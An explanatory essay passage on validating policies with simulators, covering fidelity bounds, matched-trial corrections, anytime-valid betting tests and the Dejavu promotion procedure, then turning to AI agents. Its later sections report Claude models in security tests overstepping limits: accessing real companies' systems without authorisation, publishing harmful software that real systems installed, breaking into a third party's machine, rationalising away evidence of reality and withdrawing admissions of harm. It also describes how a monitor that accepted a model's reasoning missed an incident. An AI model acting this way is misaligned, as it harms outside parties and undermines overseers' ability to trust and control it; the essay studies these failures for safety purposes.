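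The study ran entirely in software, with the detailed simulator standing in for the real robot, so the gap function bounds the difference between two models. To satisfy the fidelity rule, engineers would have to collect the same data from the real robot, which the team leaves to future work. At the plant, this would mean running the reactor from every grid state at every flow, including the dangerous ones.

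The guarantee, which holds with a probability of about 96%, also covers only the average path. If a robot swerves too far left in half its runs and too far right in the other half, its average path is safely down the middle. The published bound allows the position to be wrong by about 0.11 units in a hundredth of a second, although the robot can drive at most 0.01 units in that time. A controller that really prepared for errors of that size could hardly steer, so the collision-free runs are better evidence for the controller than the bound is.

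It is hard to establish a limit on a simulator's error that holds in every scenario, and sometimes it is enough to know how often the simulator goes badly wrong. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates how large the gap between simulator and reality can be in 50%, 90% or any other share of scenarios. A scenario can be a set of operating conditions or a survey question.

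Suppose the plant has run ten times under the same conditions. The peak temperature averaged 82 degrees, with a confidence interval from 80.5 to 83.5, and the simulator predicts 80. The observed gap is 2 degrees, but Lin and colleagues would record 3.5, the largest gap consistent with the interval. They then sort the recorded gaps from all scenarios and read off the percentiles. Because some intervals don't contain the true average, they use a slightly higher percentile. If the intervals are right 87% of the time, the figure for 90% of scenarios comes from the 91.3rd percentile.

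A scenario with few real measurements has a wide interval and therefore a large recorded gap. Missing data counts against the simulator, as it does under the fidelity rule.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to four language models that imitated people's answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o performed most consistently. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but they did badly on the hardest ones, and an average score could have hidden this.

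The method provides little information about rare failures. With 235 questions, the guaranteed share of scenarios is about 10.5 percentage points below the nominal share, so the guarantee at any point on the curve covers at most about 89.5% of scenarios. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so reducing it to 1 point would take roughly a hundred times as many. The guarantee also requires the new scenario to come from the same population as the old ones, which rules out a flow that the plant has never used.

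### Correcting the simulator with matched trials

A gap doesn't have to be small if engineers can measure it and subtract it. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe two methods that do this. In SureSim, Badithela and colleagues run the same test in simulation and in reality, for example by having a robot move the same red box from the same starting position. They use the differences to correct a much larger number of simulations. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

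average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs.

Sim2Val, by Luo and colleagues, also needs matched pairs, but uses the simulated result as a control variate, a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the one being estimated. If a real trial took place in conditions where the simulator predicts unusually good results, the method lowers that trial's result accordingly. With the best choice of adjustment, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² of its original value, where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about 81%, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

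With either method, a large but constant gap can be better than a small but erratic one. Suppose the engineers have two reactor simulators and 25 matched runs for each, and can run as many simulations as they like.

| Simulator | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 degrees | 0.5 degrees | ±0.2 degrees |
| B | 0 degrees | 5 degrees | ±2.1 degrees |

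Simulator A is always wrong by about the same amount, so the engineers need only a few runs to correct it. Simulator B is right on average, but they need many runs to find that out. Simulator A's advantage largely disappears when the result is only pass or fail, because the gap between simulation and reality can then be constant only if the two always agree, or if one always passes and the other always fails.

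The correction holds only for the conditions where the engineers measured it. For example, simulator A might be off by 5 degrees at high flow and 12 at low flow. The engineers may also be unable to get matched pairs if they can't reproduce the real conditions in the simulator.

Chen and Weng's own method does not require pairs. It uses an anytime-valid test, which stays valid no matter how often the engineers check the results. An ordinary significance test is valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance. Someone who repeats it after every trial and stops at the first significant result will get far more than 5% false positives.

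An anytime-valid test can treat evidence as winnings from a series of fair bets. Suppose the engineers want to refute the claim that at least 10% of runs at some setting end in an emergency shutdown. They start with one unit of play money. A run without a shutdown multiplies it by 1.1, and a shutdown multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

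so they can't expect to gain. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that their chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. If they do reach 20, they can reject the claim at the 5% level and stop. This takes 32 runs without a shutdown. The zero-failure formula needs 29, but only if the engineers choose that number beforehand, so the freedom to stop at any time costs three extra runs.

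More generally, the money staked against a claimed average μ changes after each result *y* according to

*M*ₜ(μ) = *M*ₜ₋₁(μ) × [1 + λₜ(*y*ₜ − μ)],

where the engineers choose the stake λₜ before they see *y*ₜ. Their 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of μ against which the money has never reached 20.

Chen and Weng use a bank of simulators to choose the stakes. Each simulator supplies a predicted average and variance, and they give more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real results well. Good predictions make the money grow faster, which narrows the interval. The interval stays valid even when bad predictions lose money, because only real results settle the bets. They prove this for any set of simulators, provided the real trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. Without any real trials, the interval contains every possible value.

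They tested the method on artificial data and on results from three robots: a humanoid following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm doing a peg-in-hole task, and a four-legged robot recovering from a push. Its intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, though with ten trials or fewer the improvement was only about 10%. The comparison excludes SureSim, which suited only the humanoid's task. For the other two robots, the "simulators" were artificial distributions not fitted to the robots, so those results show that the betting is efficient but not that simulating a robot improves its efficiency.

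The procedure therefore determines what counts as a good simulator. SureSim works best when the gap between simulated and real results is constant, while Chen and Weng's bank should include a simulator whose average and variance are close to the real ones. Simulator A would be a poor basis for betting unless someone first added the missing 5 degrees to its results.

All these methods reduce the number of real trials the new policy needs, but none eliminates them. Fewer trials are valuable for a robot that might drop a box, but at the plant even the first run at low flow may burst the vessel.

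### Paying for information

When real trials are acceptable, someone still has to decide when to run one. *Virtual vs. Real*, the 2017 paper on tuning a physical system, is an early example of leaving that choice to an algorithm at every step. It treats the real cost of a setting θ as the simulated cost plus an unknown error:

*J*(θ) = *J*sim(θ) + *J*err(θ).

A simulation reduces uncertainty only about *J*sim, while an experiment gives direct evidence about the sum. The algorithm would therefore always choose an experiment if it did not divide the information expected from each option by the effort it takes.

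The designer states in advance how large the simulator's error is likely to be, and nobody has to prove that the simulator is faithful or inadequate. If this estimate is too low, the algorithm will rely too heavily on the simulator. When data are lacking, the algorithm tests more. It has no option to abstain when a trial is too dangerous.

The paper's "effort" covers time and wear, but a designer could include expected harm. Suppose a simulation takes 1 unit of effort and provides 0.1 units of information, while a trial on the reactor takes 8 and provides 1. The trial gives more information per unit of effort, 0.125 against 0.1. If the trial also has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, adding the expected harm of 10 raises its effort to 18 and lowers its ratio to 0.056. The simulation is then the better choice, but this method protects the plant only if the 10% estimate is accurate.

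Later methods limit the risk more directly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) cites SafeAPT (Kaushik and colleagues, 2022), which selects among policies trained in simulation by running a safety-constrained search on real data. The planned vending-machine experiments also had a loss budget, but it relied on estimates from the simulator whose accuracy was in doubt.

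### Certifying the policy instead of the simulator

Engineers don't need to know whether a simulator is faithful if they can show in some other way that the new policy is safe. Tangri and Calliess propose a procedure called Dejavu, which uses a simulator only to train the candidate policy. It then uses real records of the baseline policy to decide whether to deploy the candidate, which does not act in the world before passing this test.

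This approach puts the burden of proof on the candidate policy, so the baseline policy stays in place if the evidence is inconclusive. It avoids the choice between the necessity rule and the fidelity rule because the engineers neither run a trial of the candidate nor accept the simulator's result for it.

A policy is "safe" here if its expected total cost is no higher than a limit, ℓ. Every step of an episode, such as one shift at the plant, has a cost between zero and a known maximum, and later costs count for less in the total.

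Estimating the candidate's cost from the baseline's records requires importance weighting. The weight of a record is the probability that the candidate would make the recorded choice, divided by the probability that the baseline would. Suppose the plant has records of 100 shifts. On each shift, the baseline chooses at random, with an 80% chance of high flow and a 20% chance of medium flow. The candidate would choose each half the time.

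| Flow | Weight | Shifts | Alarms | Weighted alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 80 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

The baseline caused 8 alarms in 100 shifts, but the weighted total for the candidate is 12.5. This matches the average of the alarm rates on high-flow shifts (5%) and medium-flow shifts (20%). If the limit were 10%, the estimate would count against the candidate, even though the plant has never used the candidate.

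When an episode contains many decisions, their weights multiply. Ten choices of medium flow in a row would have a weight of about 9,500, so one unusual episode could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the combined weight, at about 2.72 in their experiments. The cap can only lower the estimated cost, which makes an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. Their proof avoids this problem by assuming that the weights never exceed the cap. They make this assumption more plausible by penalising the candidate during training for behaving differently from the baseline.

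### The promotion test and its error budget

The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The engineers collect a batch of episodes under the baseline policy and calculate the candidate's weighted cost in each.
2. They use the betting method to find an upper bound on the average weighted cost.
3. They add an allowance for costs that might arise after the recorded part of an episode.
4. If the total is no higher than ℓ, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise they collect another batch.
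5. If the candidate hasn't passed by the time they reach a data limit, or it looks unlikely to, they reject it.

Because the bound is anytime-valid, the engineers can check it after every batch without raising the error rate.

The price is a large amount of data. Tangri and Calliess prove that a test with error rate α needs, on average, at least

2 ln(1/α) × Γ/*s*

episodes. Here *s* is how far the candidate's expected weighted cost falls below the limit, and Γ is how far the highest possible weighted cost exceeds it. (The allowance for later costs tightens the limit slightly.) Suppose each episode has one decision, an accident costs 1, the limit is 0.01 and α is 5%. Even if the candidate never causes an accident, the test needs at least about 1,620 episodes. The zero-failure formula needed only 299 clean runs for a 1% bound, but those would be runs of the new policy. The 1,620 episodes come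 from the baseline, so collecting them adds no new danger.

A company that keeps improving its policy will run many tests, and the chances of error add up. If each test had a 5% error rate, the combined bound after 20 tests would be 100%, which promises nothing. Tangri and Calliess instead set a total budget, 7.5% in their experiments, and release it in shrinking shares:

1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, and so on.

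These add up to 1 however long the series continues. In the simplest version, the first test would have an error rate of 3.75%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%.

Dejavu saves data by reusing a failed candidate's records to test the next one, and by passing a successful candidate's share of the error budget to the next test. The share can be passed on because the guarantee covers only whether an unsafe policy ever goes into use. If the successful candidate was safe, its share was not used, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later errors make no difference to it. In a long series of successes, each test's error rate approaches about 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero. Including another 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe, the chance that any policy ever in use exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

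### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged figure has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In PointGoal, an agent has to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and in IcyLake it has to cross a small grid without stepping on icy tiles. The "real" environment was a second simulation, less favourable than the one used for training. In IcyLake, for example, the success probability was 50% in training and 30% to 40% in the second simulation.

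| Benchmark | One unit of cost for each step | Cost limit | "Real" steps used per run, on average | Average weight after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Above 3.21 metres per second | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | In a hazard | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | On an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than HCPI and SPiDR, the two other methods that stayed safe. HCPI, a safety test from 2015, barely improved on the initial policy. SPiDR trains policies in simulation with a penalty where plausible simulators disagree, then deploys them without a test. It used no real data in the main comparison, but the team had tuned its penalty for each task with trial runs in the "real" environment. CPO, which learns directly in that environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the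 safety limit.

These results do little to confirm the 10% guarantee. Even if none of 20 runs had ever used an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof, and one of the proof's assumptions did not hold. The average weight would be 1 if the cap never took effect, but it was below 1 on all three tasks, so the cap was removing some of the candidates' estimated cost.

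Tangri and Calliess give a formula for how much cost the cap could hide. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of HalfCheetahVelocity, the hidden cost could be as high as 20, four times the limit. For PointGoal, the same calculation gives 8, which equals the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the cap removes most weight late in an episode, when costs count least. They also checked the policies in separate episodes. But a plant owner who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the average weight at 1, either by allowing smaller changes to the policy or by raising the cap and collecting more data.

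### Whether the simulator's quality matters

According to Tangri and Calliess, the simulator's quality affects only how much real data the procedure needs, not the safety guarantee. Their proof supports this if its assumptions hold, because no step uses the simulator's predictions. A bad simulator produces bad candidates, which the test usually rejects.

The simulator's optimism affects whether a candidate can be certified at all, as well as how much data that takes. If the simulator is so optimistic that every candidate it produces is unsafe, no amount of data will properly certify one, so the plant stays safe but never gets a better policy. A moderately optimistic simulator produces candidates close to the cost limit, and halving the margin *s* at least doubles the minimum number of episodes.

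A poor simulator can also affect safety by undermining the assumption about weights. Training penalizes the candidate for departing from the baseline only in the states it visits in simulation. If the real reactor spends time in other states, the two policies may differ much more there than they did in training. More weights would then exceed the cap, and the test would underestimate the candidate's cost. The engineers can watch for this by checking the average weight.

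The procedure also requires the candidate to be independent of the data used to test it. Engineers normally improve a simulator by fitting it to the latest measurements or by changing it when a policy fails. If they do either with the current baseline's records and then test a new candidate on the same records, the candidate may pass because its training suited that data. They can still improve the simulator with records from earlier baselines.

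### Actions that the baseline never takes

The most important limitation is that records cannot show how safe an action is if the baseline never took it. Suppose the baseline always uses high flow and the candidate would use low flow half the time. The plant has records of 100 shifts, all at high flow, with 5 alarms. Each record has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted alarm rate for the candidate is 2.5%. The candidate looks twice as safe as the baseline, although the records contain no information about low flow.

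The average weight is 0.5 instead of 1, so the engineers can tell that half of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the data, but not what low flow would do. This is the same problem as a gap that is invisible in data from the current policy, and reweighting can't solve it. The procedure can't evaluate the setting the engineers want to test unless the baseline sometimes uses it, and making the baseline use it would itself be a real trial.

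If the plant already used low flow on 1% of runs, the engineers could propose candidates that used it on 2%, then 4%, then 8%. Each would stay close to its predecessor, and seven promotions would be enough to reach low flow on every run. But a limit on the average runaway rate can miss a dangerous action that is still rare. Suppose low flow causes a runaway one time in ten, high flow never does, and the limit is one runaway per 100 runs. A policy that uses low flow on 8% of runs has an average rate of 0.8%, so the test could correctly certify it. The engineers would also need a separate limit on the runaway rate among low-flow runs.

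Very severe harms make testing harder because the amount of data needed grows with the maximum possible harm. If the harm from the worst accident is 1,000 times the candidate's margin below the limit, a test with a 5% error rate needs at least about 16,000 single-decision episodes. The proof doesn't apply if the harm has no known maximum.

Some decisions have no safe baseline. NASA had no established way to bring back a shuttle with a hole in its wing, and it had to make that decision once rather than over thousands of similar episodes. The driverless-car company has a baseline in its present software, but that software injures people. The company could use the procedure to show that an update keeps injuries below a limit that the present software already meets. If the limit were too strict for the present software to meet, the procedure would begin with an unsafe policy and its guarantee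 would fail from the start.

Tangri and Calliess also assume that episodes are independent and that the environment doesn't change. A reactor that runs continuously while deposits build up in its cooling jacket violates both assumptions. Last year's records were collected when the jacket was cleaner, so a candidate that passed on them might be unsafe by the time it controls the valve.

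## When the agent judges its own evidence

An AI agent working alone often has no statistician to check its plans. By Kaplow's reasoning, an agent that knows the probabilities and losses doesn't need a burden of proof, and having to meet one could only make its choices worse. A designer who imposes one therefore has to explain what it adds to the agent's own estimates.

### What a rule adds to an estimate

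One reason to require a trial regardless of the agent's estimates is that they may be biased towards the action it prefers. Suppose the plant's controller estimates a 0.1% chance that a new setting is dangerous and proposes switching to it without a trial, at an expected cost of 1. Requiring a trial raises the expected cost to about 8.2, so the rule wastes 7.2 if the controller is right. But if the true chance is 5%, the expected cost is 50 without a trial and 20.3 with one, so the rule saves almost 30. The rule is worth having if the controller makes this mistake with more than about one setting in five.

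This reply works only if nobody knows the size of the bias. An owner who knew that the controller always understated danger by a factor of 50 could multiply its estimates by 50. The reply also fails if the controller can meet the burden by being confident. A controller that is sure of everything will always meet a requirement to be 98.9% sure, so the burden has to be something the engineers can count, such as 282 clean comparisons at the relevant flow.

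Another answer is that the people who would bear the harm can't inspect the estimate. This argument is weak if the controller uses a published formula and records its inputs, since anyone can then repeat the calculation. It is much stronger if the estimate comes from a neural network, which may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the estimate.

An inspector can also audit a fixed rule, for example by checking whether the controller ran a trial before it moved the valve, without knowing what the controller believed. But the rule has to refer to something that is recorded, and it has to lead to roughly the right decisions. "Always run a trial first" is easy to audit, but it would be a terrible rule for a reactor where the trial could do as much harm as the accident it is meant to prevent.

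So the objection succeeds against placing a burden of proof on an agent whose estimates are accurate and open to inspection. Whether it succeeds for current AI agents depends on how they treat evidence during a task.

### Three models on the real internet

On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in the network of a fictional company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in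 six of them.

Anthropic followed with a longer study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The researchers paused the records at chosen moments and asked the models questions. They also edited the records and had the models continue from them many times, to see which edits changed what the models did.

Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the company's system was real but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. When the researchers questioned it later, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. They then asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company, and it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

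Mythos 5 planned to publish harmful software in a public registry. Early on, it noticed signs that it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued its connections' security certificates, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. It published the software, and 15 real systems installed it. Most or all of these were probably security scanners, but the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

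The researchers later showed each piece of evidence from this run, by itself, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies labelled 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems, while the model had labelled only 1% that way during the run. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, so something about the earlier steps in the run must have distorted its interpretation.

The model also revised its stated probabilities in a suspicious direction. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Anthropic reports that when the model had admitted some possibility of harm and was challenged in the same way, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

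An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic thought this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. It also cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and the September study shows why that caution was needed. When the researchers replayed the research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If one bad argument carried over from each decision to the next,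 the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to correct.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. But in September the company was still assessing its own products, and it relied heavily on language models to grade the answers.

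An outside investigation would help. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by late November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a different document. METR's November report on Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

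### Two questions about simulation

The plant's controller can tell its simulator readings from its reactor readings, but it has to judge whether the simulator matches the world. The Claude models had to judge whether they were in a simulator at all. Evidence on one question may be useless for the other, and a more realistic simulator makes the second question harder.

Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that it is in a simulation, because it was told so in its instructions. It then finds something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that its surroundings are real rises from 5% to about 34%, and another independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 84%. But if the simulation's builders have copied those features faithfully, the findings are equally likely in both places and the chance stays at 5%, and in a perfect simulator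 no finding could change it.

By this standard, the date 2026 was not evidence of a simulation, because a real system would have shown the same date. The model presumably expected an earlier date because most of its training text was older.

Anthropic suggests a more general source of bias. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That guess would usually have been right during training, but it becomes dangerous in deployment, where a much larger share of environments are real.

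### Treating consequences as real

The obvious remedy is for an agent to treat the consequences of its actions as real unless someone has shown that they are not, because attacking a real outsider is worse than failing an exercise. If it is 200 times as bad, the agent should go ahead with the attack only when the chance that its surroundings are real is below 0.5%. Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%, ten times the threshold. Its revised figure, if that meant the 1 to 2%, was still at least twice the threshold.

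The presumption would have mattered most for the research model. While deliberating, it labelled 31% of its evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Under the presumption, evidence this mixed would not have been enough to establish that it was in a simulation. The replays suggest that this would have changed the model's behavior. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and never stopped when the opening said that the internet was simulated.

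Mythos 5 is a harder case. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point where it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped using that route only when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A presumption that lets such a model weigh the evidence would probably make its language more cautious without changing its actions.

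The presumption would have changed nothing for Opus 4.7, which already believed that the company was real but lacked permission to act against it. In replays of the unchanged record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a domain registration that showed an established business left the rate at 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. An agent therefore also needs to presume that it lacks authorisation for anything outside its stated task.

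Writing such presumptions into the instructions may not be enough. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run and, close to its harmful actions, reminded it which systems were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the start would probably have had little effect by the end.

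The agent also needs a way to abstain. When the researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to give up, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

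### What the models had been told

It is tempting to reply that the models did what they had been told. Anthropic's prompts said that there was no internet, and its July account called the resulting belief arguably reasonable. Outside experts put much of the blame on the testers. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report the view of Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that security firms have to make sure their sandboxes work. (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that might do harm.)

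The testers' fault doesn't excuse the agents' reasoning, though. The instruction was strong evidence at first. Once a model could reach what looked like the internet, at least part of what the testers had said was in doubt, and the rest deserved less trust too. We would expect a human security tester who found an open door to a neighbouring company to call someone.

A wrongly connected cable doesn't explain every case. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 still went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

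### Tests that have to look real

A better objection, from testers, is that a test must resemble the world to measure what a model would do there, so a realistic target is not by itself a sign that the target is real. If an agent refused every attack that might have real victims, testers couldn't find out how capable it was.

The presumption doesn't have to go that far. Testers can name the machines that belong to the exercise, and the agent can attack those and leave everything else alone. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had made clear what was in scope. The agent can't prove from inside a good simulation that the consequences are not real, so the proof has to come from the people who built the environment and checked its connections.

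Such an agent would also be easier to test. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they had correctly written that their surroundings were simulated. So the result doesn't show what the newer models would do if they believed their surroundings were real.

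This problem is growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models voice suspicions of being in a test more often than any other recent ones, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they know they are being watched. An agent's suspicions would matter much less to its testers if it acted the same way in tests and in the real world.

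### Agents that can consult a simulator

An agent that takes consequences seriously has good reason to simulate a risky step before taking it, but there is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents do this. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that process both text and images. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm and push boxes to marked squares.

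At each step, a model could either act or try the step in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's current state, so there could be no material gap between the two. For seven of the nine models, the table shows how many cases included at least one simulated step and the average success rate with and without the simulator.

| Model | Cases with a simulated step | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
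|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator, and their gains were small. On the frozen lake, the task most like a dangerous action, GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%, but four of the nine models got worse. When Qian and colleagues made the models simulate every action first, average success fell on all four tasks, and by more than when the simulator was optional.

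The models tended to repeat simulations without making progress. Runs with more simulated steps succeeded less often, probably because models simulated more when they were already confused, not because the simulations caused the failures. In a separate set of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator, models often used it to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing each with what the model has observed.

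The study used games and short exercises where mistakes hurt nobody, and it included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing released in 2026. Lu and colleagues' market agent, by contrast, made better decisions after experimenting on a laboratory copy. The study's result still shows a gap in the fidelity rule. Even if engineers prove that a simulator is faithful, an agent may not use it or may misread its output. For a decision that matters, they need to test the agent and the simulator together.

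### Who should judge

The agent is the easiest judge to use and has seen all the evidence, but it has usually chosen a plan by the time the evidence becomes important. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same abilities as the original and were much less committed to an answer, so even a second review by the same model without the history would have been an improvement. However, the copies only had to label pieces of evidence, not decide whether to give up a task.

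A different model can watch the agent and flag or block its actions. Anthropic tried two such monitors on the records of the incidents. One reads the record afterwards, and the other, part of Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before it happens.

| Record | Monitor that reads afterwards | Monitor that checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
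| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Research model | Would have flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% |

The first monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But the reasoning can also help, since the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was doing.

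A judge can adopt an agent's error by accepting its argument. Suppose an agent wrongly declares 100 real environments to be simulations. An independent judge that catches 90% of such mistakes misses 10. If the agent's argument persuades the judge in 60 of the cases, and the judge catches 90% of the other 40, it misses 64. The statistical tests similarly required a candidate policy to be independent of the data used to test it. For a judge, independence means seeing the raw evidence before the agent's interpretation, and preferably having a different training history.

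Unlike either model, a human has authority over the scope of the task. Opus 4.7 could have debated indefinitely whether the company had agreed to take part, when the operator could have answered in a sentence. But people who rely on the agent's summary can share its error. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of answers, and in 27% if they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. People can also misplace the burden of proof on their own, as NASA's managers did with Columbia.

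Asking for approval also uses up the operator's attention. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes Anthropic's concern that constant approval requests tire people, who then review them less carefully. Suppose an operator catches 90% of dangerous requests when there are five a day, but only 50% when there are 200. If a monitor forwards five requests a day, including 80% of the dangerous ones, the operator catches 72% of all dangerous requests, compared with 50% if the operator reviewed all 200. The 28% that are still missed are a reason to keep technical barriers as well, such as a network connection that reaches only the machines in the exercise.

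Developers can also find an agent's questions inconvenient, and this can influence how they train it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees had found much more usable. That version's training penalised unnecessary questions and left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Because the same version had both changes, comparing the two versions can't show whether the penalty alone did any harm. The penalty is still a good reason not to let the agent alone decide when to ask.
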